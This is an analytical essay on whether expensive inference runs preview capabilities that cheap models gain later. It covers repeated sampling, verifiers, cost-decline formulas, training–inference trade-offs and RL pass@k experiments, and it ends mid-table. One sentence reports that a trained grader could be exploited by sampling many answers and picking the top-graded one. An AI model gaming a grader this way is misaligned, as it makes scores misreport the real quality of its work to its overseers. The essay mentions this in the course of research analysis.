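# Expensive inference runs as an early preview of capabilities later available cheaply

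## What the argument claims and what it means to spend more on a query

A large language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its developer pays for computation during both training and inference. Training happens before release and fits the model's internal numbers to a huge body of text. Inference happens each time someone sends the finished model a query, and *inference compute* is the computation used to produce the answer. It used to be almost free. In *RL for LLMs*, the slides for a Stanford lecture, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) puts the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under a penny. Laboratories now sometimes spend thousands of dollars on one problem. A *costly run* is a test that uses far more inference compute per task than an ordinary user would pay for.

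According to the *preview argument*, a cheap model will achieve in one to two years what a costly run achieves today. If that is right, anyone willing to pay for such a run can see now what ordinary models will be able to do by then.

### Ways to spend more

The simplest way to spend more on a query is to let the model write more before it answers. It produces a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the model can build on a partial result or backtrack from a mistake. The model generates tokens one at a time, so a chain ten times as long takes about ten times as long to finish. Brown says that OpenAI's o1 ran for seconds, o3 for minutes, a system that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and current set-ups for days or weeks.

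Longer reasoning chains are not always more accurate. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared short and long chains from eight open models on mathematics and science questions. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B got 45% right with long chains and 22% with short ones, while DeepSeek-R1 got 48% right with long chains and 61% with short ones.

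A second option is to send the same query many times and choose among the answers, which differ because sampling is partly random. A majority vote takes the most common answer. This works only if the model already gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, so the gains level off early, at under 100 samples according to Brown. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports that a vote among 64 samples raised o1's score from 74% to 83% on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, but only from 77.3% to 78.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

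Choosing among attempts with a *verifier* works better than taking a vote. A verifier is anything that tells right answers from wrong ones, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a trained grader or a person. With a perfect verifier, one correct attempt in a thousand is enough. Evaluators therefore distinguish *pass@1*, the share of tasks solved in one attempt, from *pass@k*, the share solved at least once in k attempts. When OpenAI ranked 1,000 samples with a trained grader, o1 reached 93% on AIME. A programming version of o1 scored 213 points under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allow 50 submissions per problem. It scored 362, enough for a gold medal, when it was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and could use the contest's own marking as the verifier.

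Search combines the two approaches. The system develops several partial solutions in parallel, scores them, drops the weak ones and extends the rest. The hard part is scoring unfinished solutions. Agarwal and colleagues tested beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step, and found that widening the beam either left accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

Agents, meaning models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line, can use extra compute in all these ways at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave agents budgets of millions of tokens on seven benchmarks and found that no single approach worked best on all of them. Separate parallel attempts helped most on question-answering and least on tasks where the agent had to build something up in a persistent environment.

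### What o1 and o3 changed

People had used prompts for years to get models to produce chains of thought. For o1, in September 2024, OpenAI trained the skill directly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. o1 solved 74% of a set of AIME problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o. OpenAI also published a chart showing that o1's accuracy rose steadily as it used more computation to think about each question.

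In December 2024, OpenAI greatly increased the compute used per query with o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports how the model did on ARC-AGI, ARC Prize's set of visual puzzles that are easy for people and had been very hard for language models. ARC Prize ran o3 with 6 samples per puzzle and then with 1,024. The larger setting scored higher and cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. Dividing the token counts by the sample counts gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, so the larger setting was the smaller one repeated about 170 times. How o3 used the samples is not public. ARC Prize suggested a guided search over chains of thought, but called this speculation.

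It also claimed that no amount of extra computation would have brought GPT-4 to the same result. This matters for the preview argument because a record like this reflects both a new model and a big budget, and only the budget's contribution is a matter of price.

### Why scores follow the logarithm of spending

OpenAI's o1 chart has a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a straight line on it means that each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord objected that readers were taking these lines for healthy progress when they show costs rising exponentially. He compared them with the similar curves in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 experiment in which Bradley Brown and colleagues simply reran models up to thousands of times and kept any correct answer. Ord guessed that o1 does better than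 this brute-force approach, but he did not think the published chart could establish it.

The shape comes from the spread of difficulty across a benchmark. If one attempt solves a task with probability p, then k independent attempts solve it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks in four equal groups, with success rates per attempt of 100%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%. On average, one attempt at each task would solve about 28 tasks, ten attempts 44, a hundred 68 and a thousand 91. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds between 16 and 24 tasks, because the tasks in another group become likely to be solved.

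Real benchmarks have this structure. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with repeated attempts, but the average over all problems improves much more slowly because a long tail of problems is almost never solved in one attempt. One model in the study had no such tail, and its average did not show this slowdown. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a similar pattern for agents. The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows with the time a skilled person would need, so a larger budget lets the agent complete somewhat longer tasks.

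For work that varies in quality, the gain from extra samples can be calculated. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures quality in Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. If one pile holds ten random samples and another holds one, the best of the eleven is in the larger pile ten times out of eleven. Ten times as many samples is therefore worth 400 points, however many there were to begin with, provided something can pick out the best one. The agents in that study kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but past a certain point they gained less from continuing a session than they would have from starting new ones.

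So the logarithm is closer to an upper limit on how fast scores rise with compute than to a law. No score can exceed 100%, and many curves flatten earlier. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), longer sessions usually improved accuracy at first, but then it levelled off or fell.

### The argument and its early statements

Laid out in steps, the preview argument runs:

1. With enough inference compute, a laboratory can get a result today that ordinary use of today's models does not give.
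2. The cost of any fixed level of performance falls by a large and fairly steady factor each year.
3. The fall applies to this result too, and continues until the cost is one that ordinary users will pay.
4. So a cheap model will deliver the result after a delay that can be calculated.

The idea predates o1. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) observed that a company serving millions of users has a strong incentive to reduce the computation per query. The public therefore sees a weaker version of a model than is available to anyone who pays for more computation. Villalobos and Atkinson suggested that evaluators use the stronger version to anticipate what would later be available at scale.

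After the o3 test, ARC Prize advised readers to "plan for these capabilities to become competitive with human work" before long, because cost for performance would probably improve quickly. A month later, Ord used the same result to temper the expectations of the many people who had read it as three months of progress since o1. He estimated that costs fall about fourfold a year, so a run a thousand times too expensive showed what would become affordable in 2030. In a companion essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he saw a benefit in the delay. If the first human-level systems cost more than human labour, researchers could study them and show them to political leaders before they transform society.

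Later versions of the argument are bolder. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) makes the broadest claim, that any capability that exists now will soon be very cheap if price trends hold. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain imagined the first AI able to replicate the web interface of a complex economic model doing so for $50,000. If the most aggressive cost reductions hold, he wrote, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Brown titled a slide "Test-time compute is a window into the future" and suggested that what costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year.

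### Three claims of rising strength

These statements slide between claims that need different evidence.

The weakest version of the argument, the *score version*, claims that a cheap model will later reach the same benchmark score as an expensive run. It is about the *fixed-score price*, the lowest cost per task at which any available model reaches a given score. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, distinguishes this price from the usual benchmark result, which is the score reached at a fixed level of spending. The score version can be tested directly against price records.

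The *ability version* adds that the cheap model will do as well as the costly run on new tasks of the same kind. A price record cannot establish this, and Denain gave reasons to doubt it in his Epoch AI piece. Developers often make cheap models by *distillation*, training them on the outputs of a stronger or more expensive model. He noted that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Part of the measured price fall might be an artefact of this benchmark advantage. He also thought that models below some size may be too small to have strong general abilities as agents, however they are distilled.

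A *checkable task* is one that a program can quickly and reliably mark as right or wrong. The *uncheckable-work version* extends the claim to other work, such as strategy advice or a literature review. This version may fail at step 1, because the costly run may do little better than an ordinary one and so preview little or nothing. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that repeated sampling can make good use of about a million times more inference compute when verification is cheap, but only about 30 times more when it is expensive. AISI found that on HealthBench, where graders score medical answers against physicians' criteria, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

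### How long the delay should be

The *cost premium* is the cost per task of the costly run divided by the cost at which the capability would be widely used. The *annual price factor* is how many times cheaper a fixed level of performance becomes in a year. After t years a premium P has shrunk to P divided by the price factor to the power t, and it is gone when that equals 1. The *lead time*, from the costly run to the first cheap model that matches it, is therefore

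lead time in years = ln(cost premium) / ln(annual price factor).

| Cost premium | Prices fall 4x a year | 5x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 years | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 4.0 |

Denain roughly estimated the price factor at 5 to 10 a year. At those rates, "one to two years" holds for premiums between about 5 and 100. A premium of 5 takes one year at 5x, and a premium of 100 takes two years at 10x. A thousandfold premium would take three years even at 10x.

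Much of the apparent disagreement among the early statements comes from using different premiums. ARC Prize compared o3's smaller configuration, at $27 a puzzle, with the roughly $5 it had paid people, a premium of about 5. Ord compared the larger configuration, at about $3,000, with a person at $3, a premium of about 1,000. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they imply waits that differ by years. Brown's drop from $1 million to $100 is a premium of 10,000, which would take four years to eliminate if prices fell tenfold a year.

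The formula is also consistent with logarithmic returns. Suppose a tenfold budget adds 10 points to a score and prices fall tenfold a year. Cheap models then gain 10 points a year, and each further tenfold increase in an expensive run's budget previews one more year of their progress. But this assumes that each new generation of models reaches every score at the same fraction of the old cost, which is doubtful. METR thinks newer models probably reach some scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any price. McFadyen and colleagues found that the gains between generations came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less from efficiency. A new model with gains like these could match an expensive run well before the calculated date, while a small, cheap model whose score levels off below the target as spending rises would never match it, however far the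 price per token fell.

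## Why a cheap model might later match a costly run

A developer can often reach the same performance either by training a model more or by letting it compute for longer on each query. Where this holds, a costly run today does roughly what a better-trained model would do at an ordinary price.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave the first good measurement of this trade between training and inference compute. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, a method for learning a game through self-play. It combines a network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a tree search, which calls the network repeatedly to look ahead. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. On a 9-by-9 board, ten times more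 training compute let him cut inference compute about 15-fold at the same playing strength, until the search was down to a single position.

Jones had not expected training and search during play to substitute for each other so readily. His explanation was that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the Hex tests and found that the rate at which inference could replace training changed with the player's strength. For weak players, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 required about 40 times more inference compute. For strong players, cutting it by a factor of 40 required about 13 times more, and at perfect play no further trade was possible. They then estimated rates for language models from published results. Extra inference could sometimes replace a hundredfold increase in training compute,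 roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so they concluded that existing models could simulate a model larger than any yet built, at least on some tasks.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, tested the trade on competition problems for high-school students. They gave a small language model extra inference compute and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. Both sides had the same total compute, training included, so the result depends on how much use the model will get. If a model M times larger generates R tokens in use for every token of its training text, the small model can spend

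M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its usual inference compute before the totals are equal. For M = 14, that is about 258 times when R is 0.16, but only 16 times when R is 22.

The small model generally won on easy and medium questions, and its advantage was greatest when it had few queries to serve. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and the compute was better spent on *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Snell and colleagues concluded that pretraining and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one. Their set-up also favoured inference somewhat, because they used the correct answers to sort questions by difficulty and did not count the compute this sorting would take in practice.

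In a more recent estimate based on public benchmark results, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million. He gives the rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but these token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The difference in compute is probably smaller still. Ord notes in his essay for Forethought that ten times more training compute usually goes with about three times more parameters (the model's internal numbers), so each token takes about three times as much compute. The better-trained model would then need four or five times less compute to reach the same score.

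| Task | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 10x | 15x | Jones |
| Most language tasks | 10x | 10–100x | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 100x | 100–1,000x | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Cheaply checked tasks, many attempts allowed | 1,000–10,000x | 100,000–1,000,000x | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| GPQA Diamond (tokens, not compute) | 10x | 14x | Ruiloba Portilla |

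The row for tasks with easily checked answers is the least certain, because Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated it over twice the range of their data and had low confidence in it. The trade generally works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*. It also varies a lot between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. For each extra token, the larger model gained five times as many points as the smaller on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents.

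An exchange rate between training and inference compute gives a rough forecast of when a cheap model might match a costly run. If Jones's rate held for language models, a run with 225 times the usual inference compute would match a model that had 100 times the training compute and used the usual amount of inference compute. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that pretraining compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. The lead-time formula gives a similar answer, 2.4 to 3.4 years, for a premium of 225 and prices that fall five- to tenfold a year. I would not read much into the agreement, because Jones's rate comes from Hex and Ord thought that the growth in pretraining had already slowed.

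### How the cost falls

The most direct way to make a costly result cheap is to train a model on the expensive run's successful solutions. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts and a verifier can identify the successes. If training on those solutions raises the success rate to one in two, the average number of attempts per solution falls from 100 to two. The developer pays for the search once, and each solution for later users costs a fiftieth as much.

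AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, learned in this way. In Ord's account for Forethought, the network first played 25,000 games against itself using a tree search, which made it much stronger but took much more compute. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice of moves and the winner of each game. The new network played better without search than the old one had, and adding search made it better still, so the developers could repeat the cycle. After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had made professional-level play possible with very little compute, but the network alone was still more than 2,000 points below its rating with search.

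Reasoning models may improve through a similar loop. A developer can take a long session that ended in a right answer, cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the rest. A model like o1 could then be worth more to its developer as a source of training data than as a product. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on many runs of o1. Public data doesn't show whether laboratories run the full loop. Ord also thought the loop might fail for language models, because it could stall early or because each round could need a larger model to learn what the last round found.

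Developers can also make a model smaller without making it worse, either through distillation or by training a small model on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only cost. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that, with the second method, 16 times more training compute could cut the cost of each query about fivefold. The scaling law in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), which covers pretraining and repeated sampling together, also favours small models with long training. Developers have been moving in this direction. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that models halve in size about every 15 months relative to the size that would minimise training cost.

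A model can also learn to use fewer tokens. Denain's piece for Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27%, and in December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

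Serving software, which runs trained models for users, has also improved. With speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which is faster than having the large model generate them one by one. Other techniques compress the model's working memory or skip earlier text that matters little for the next token.

Chips get cheaper more slowly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold price premium would take 13 years to disappear. For prices to fall five- to tenfold a year, everything else combined has to cut them 3.5- to 7-fold a year. The savings from different techniques do not simply multiply. Two techniques that both shrink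 the model, for instance, probably save less together than the product of their separate savings.

The ability version of the preview argument depends on which of these lowers the price. Cheaper chips and most improvements in serving software leave the model unchanged, so the buyer gets the costly run's ability for less money. Distillation and retraining produce a different model, which may match the costly run's score without having the same ability.

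### Who gets a capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (Nicholas Brown of RAND, not OpenAI's Noam Brown) modeled how capabilities spread as training costs fall. Those costs had also fallen steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In their model, performance depends on investment, and better chips and algorithms let each dollar buy more performance. An *access effect* lowers the investment needed for a given performance, so more people can afford it. A *performance effect* raises what every budget can achieve, including the largest. The biggest spenders therefore keep reaching new capabilities first while older ones spread. Their advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling.

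As with training, whoever can spend the most on an inference query sees a capability first. For training, Pilz and colleagues call this lead time the "critical period". During this period, developers can warn governments, test for dangerous uses and build defences, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They caution that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have such an advantage that even a better model offers little defence.

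The time to prepare for a dangerous capability can be shorter than the time until it is in ordinary use, because someone who wants a single dangerous answer does not need it to be cheap. Ord makes this point about people seeking information on chemical or biological weapons, who need high performance on only a few tasks. If a run costs $10,000 and prices fall tenfold a year, ordinary users who would pay $10 must wait three years, while an attacker who has access to the model and will pay $1,000 waits one year.

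### When the theory predicts failure

Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets the right answer. At a success rate of one in a million, a solution takes a million attempts on average, and without any successes there is nothing to train on. This fits what Snell and colleagues saw on their hardest questions. But a failed costly run does not show that cheap models will fail later, because a better-trained model may solve the problem easily.

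A run that samples many answers also needs a verifier to pick out the right one. Villalobos and Atkinson report that AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, kept improving with more samples when every program it wrote counted as a submission. When it could submit only ten, the gains levelled off because its filter did not always choose the best programs. Snell and colleagues found that a grader trained on another model's solutions was easy to exploit, even by sampling many answers and taking the one with the highest grade. When their own model revised its answers repeatedly, it turned about 38% of the correct ones into wrong ones, so they added a step to choose the best answer from the whole series. A poor verifier limits the costly run and also lets wrong answers into the training data for the cheap model.

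The cheap model may also be too small to match the costly run. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues on a critical size below which a model cannot learn rare and complex tasks, even from unlimited data, because common tasks take up its capacity. If the costly run depends on such a task, a model below that size will not match it, however much is spent on running it. The cost of the task can then fall only if the large model becomes cheaper to run, through better chips and software or shorter answers.

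Some inference may be impossible to replace with training. In the Hex tests, larger networks alone could not reach perfect play, and beyond a certain strength the player needed more search.

### Ord's objection and Denain's reply

Ord thinks language models have a similar problem. He argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer outputs useful. His example is Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, which was only somewhat better than its predecessor at the same output length. Most of the gain came from reasoning chains about 30 times longer. He estimates that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the training cost of such early models, while the longer chains made each query about 30 times more expensive. A developer can spread the training cost over more users but has to pay for the longer chains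 on every query.

Ord compared the two kinds of compute using two charts in the o1 announcement, one for reinforcement learning and one for inference. A hundredfold increase in inference raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the training line is about half as steep, he concluded that going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times more compute, though his rounded readings give about 4,000. On a later chart, o1 and o3 together climb from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which is closer to his figure.

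While reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget, scaling it up could improve models at little extra cost. Ord thought that this was ending. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it multiplies total training compute by 5.5. He estimated that a gain as large as the step between two GPT generations would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This assumes that replacing 100 times more training takes 1,000 times more inference, a figure he attributes to Jones as well as to Villalobos and Atkinson. But Jones's rate gives 225 times more inference, which would lower Ord's estimate to about 50,000 times more reinforcement learning.

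Denain replied, in his piece for Epoch AI, that the data are thin. Ord had read slopes from a few points on charts with the numbers removed from the compute axis. In his November version, Ord partly answers this with a labelled copy of the o1 chart, which confirms the hundredfold range, but there are still few points and all come from one company. Denain also argued that training methods had probably improved since o1. He pointed to an experiment in which a newer method, Scaled RL, improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, an established one. Doubling the slope would remove the whole gap Ord measured. But the experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that the slope can change.

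Denain also argues, more importantly for the preview argument, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance can fall quickly even if the best models need ever longer outputs. Ord's own charts show such a fall, with o3 needing about a third of o1's tokens for the same score, and GPT-5 about a third of o3's. If those savings compound across benchmarks, the number of tokens needed for a given score fell about ninefold in the eleven months from o1's announcement to GPT-5.

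Denain agreed with Ord that harder tasks often need more steps, so the first system to solve them may be expensive to run. If that makes record runs more expensive each year, lead times will grow even if prices keep falling at the same rate.

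## Experiments on turning many attempts into one

Researchers can test this step directly with small open models. They let a model attempt each problem hundreds of times, train it on the attempts that worked, and measure how much of the gain from repeated attempts it keeps when given only one.

### What many attempts can do

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave open models up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. Their best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from real software projects, where a fix counts if it passes the project's tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open model, fixed 15.9% of the issues when given one attempt at each. When given 250 attempts, it fixed 56% at least once. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

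Even very weak models solved more problems when given more attempts. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of a sample of competition mathematics problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000, though some of those successes may be lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted. But no Pythia model solved any of a set of programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that these models had seen too little code in training.

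They also compared models of different sizes from the same family. When they plotted scores against attempts on a logarithmic axis, the curves had nearly the same shape, with those of the better models further to the left. A better model therefore needed roughly the same fraction of a weaker model's attempts at every score. The lead-time formula relies on a similar assumption about cost from one generation of models to the next. The curves give that assumption some support, but only within a family, and they measure attempts rather than cost, which is higher per attempt for a larger model.

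For SWE-bench Lite, the formula gives two quite different forecasts, depending on which model's single attempt is the baseline. An attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $0.0072, so 250 attempts cost $1.80 per issue. One attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.17, so the premium over it is about 11. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, a single attempt at $0.17 should solve 56% of issues after 1.0 to 1.5 years, between August 2025 and the start of 2026. The premium over one attempt with DeepSeek's model is 250, which makes the wait 2.4 to 3.4 years, ending between December 2026 and the end of 2027.

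Checking these forecasts would require a record of when a system first fixed more than 56% of the same issues in a single attempt, and at what cost. Even then, the improvement might come from the agent software rather than from a better or cheaper model. In the open-source agent software that Brown and colleagues used, GPT-4o fixed 24.0% of the issues in one attempt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7%. The system that fixed 43% combined the same two models in different software.

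All of this relies on tests that can identify the working fix. On competition mathematics, Brown and colleagues also tried choosing answers without an answer key, by majority vote or with a trained grader. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best accuracy from either method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Yet the grader had sound reasoning to detect. When the researchers read 105 chains of thought that had led to right answers on easier problems, over 90% were sound.

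A user without the answer key would have got about 41% from this costly run, not 98%.

### How training raises the first-attempt score

A developer has an answer key for its training problems and can use it to train the model to be more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt. Users of the trained model then don't need a verifier.

For example, suppose for simplicity that a model is trained and tested on the same 100 problems. The problems are of four kinds, and reinforcement learning changes the model's success rate on each kind as follows.

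| Number of problems | Success rate per attempt before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 95% |
| 40 | 5% | 70% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

Training raises pass@1 from 17% to 57% and leaves pass@256 at 78%. The model can now solve in one attempt much of what used to take up to 256, but it cannot solve anything new.

The model doesn't improve on the 20 rarely solved problems because it hardly ever solves them during training. GRPO, the most common method in these experiments, typically samples eight attempts per problem. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success scores +2.6 and each failure scores −0.4, so the model shifts towards the successful attempt. If all eight fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing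 from the problem. A group of eight contains a success about a third of the time when the success rate is 5%, but only 1.6% of the time when it is 0.2%.

Training can also make rare successes less frequent. As the model concentrates on approaches that often work, it may stop trying the unusual ones that the 20 hard problems need. If it no longer solves any of those problems, pass@256 falls to 70%.

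### The evidence for a ceiling

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

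On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, 450 steps of GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. The starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning and read the solutions to the hardest ones left. Leaving aside one ambiguous case, the starting model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems it had answered. Results on programming problems, where a guess will almost never pass every test, showed the same trend.

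If Yue and colleagues are right, a model's performance over many attempts is the most that reinforcement learning will get out of it. Even after training, its performance on a single attempt may stay far below that limit. In their comparison of six training methods, the trained models' pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. Training raised the model's score with one attempt per problem (pass@1) to 77.5% on MATH-500, 39.6% on OlympiadBench and 10.8% on AIME 2025. The untrained model had scored 76.2%, 38.5% and 11.4% with two attempts, so the trained model did about as well with one attempt as the untrained model did with two.

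Some of the gain in other studies may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. When Chen and colleagues accepted any correct boxed answer, wherever it appeared in the response, the untrained model's scores rose on every benchmark. Reinforcement learning partly teaches a model to present its answer in the form the marking program accepts.

### The replies

According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the main opposing claim comes from ProRL, a 2025 study. ProRL argued that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. On this view, Yue and colleagues did not train for long enough.

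But in their own experiment, pass@256 on Omni-MATH fell with more training, from 68.3% after 150 steps to 66.6% after 300 and 63.9% after 450. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to reconcile the two findings with a two-stage theory. In the first stage, training mostly strengthens approaches that already work often, because the model seldom samples the rare ones, and the range of problems it can solve may shrink. Once the model is almost certain to choose the common approaches, training can't strengthen them much further. An occasional success with a rare approach then has more effect, and the range can expand.

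The timing in Chen and colleagues' experiment was almost the reverse. Some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training. Later, there were a growing number of previously solvable problems that the model could no longer solve. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

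Chen and colleagues blamed how training effort is divided among problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's score on hard benchmarks. The model would have learned nothing from those problems under GRPO, but their method penalised wrong answers even when all eight were wrong.

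They then built a method that gives most weight to problems the model seldom solves. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, it left pass@256 unchanged or raised it by at most 0.4 points. These results are stronger evidence that training can avoid the losses than that it can raise pass@256 by much.

Other work also traces the losses to successes that are too rare to appear in training. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, reduced the losses by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on problems it rarely solved. In a simulation in *BroRL* (2025), sampling many more attempts per training problem eliminated the losses. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts from eight to 32 with a real model, pass@k improved only slightly and remained below the starting model's.

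Larger gains came with help from a stronger model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write worked solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the student could solve. They trained the student on these before reinforcement learning and ran the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), which also used a teacher, reports that training on only 128 problems the model could not solve alone improved its AIME results at every number of attempts up to 256. Both experiments combine reinforcement learning with a little distillation, so they don't show that a model can get past the ceiling without a teacher.

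The clearest counterexample comes from a different kind of task, writing formal specifications, which state precisely what a program's output must satisfy. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to do this. The starting model solved 85.7% of 300 test problems within 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 88.2% within eight attempts and 96.3% within 256. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, and failed one that the starting model had solved. The gap between the two was still narrowing slowly, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256.

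Agents that use tools might also gain more, because they can build on what they find. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a search agent on 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts, reinforcement learning raised the number of solved questions from 77 to 81, with five gained and one lost. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as a real expansion of ability, but if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as this would occur 22% of the time.

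| Task | Attempts | Solved before training | Solved after training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
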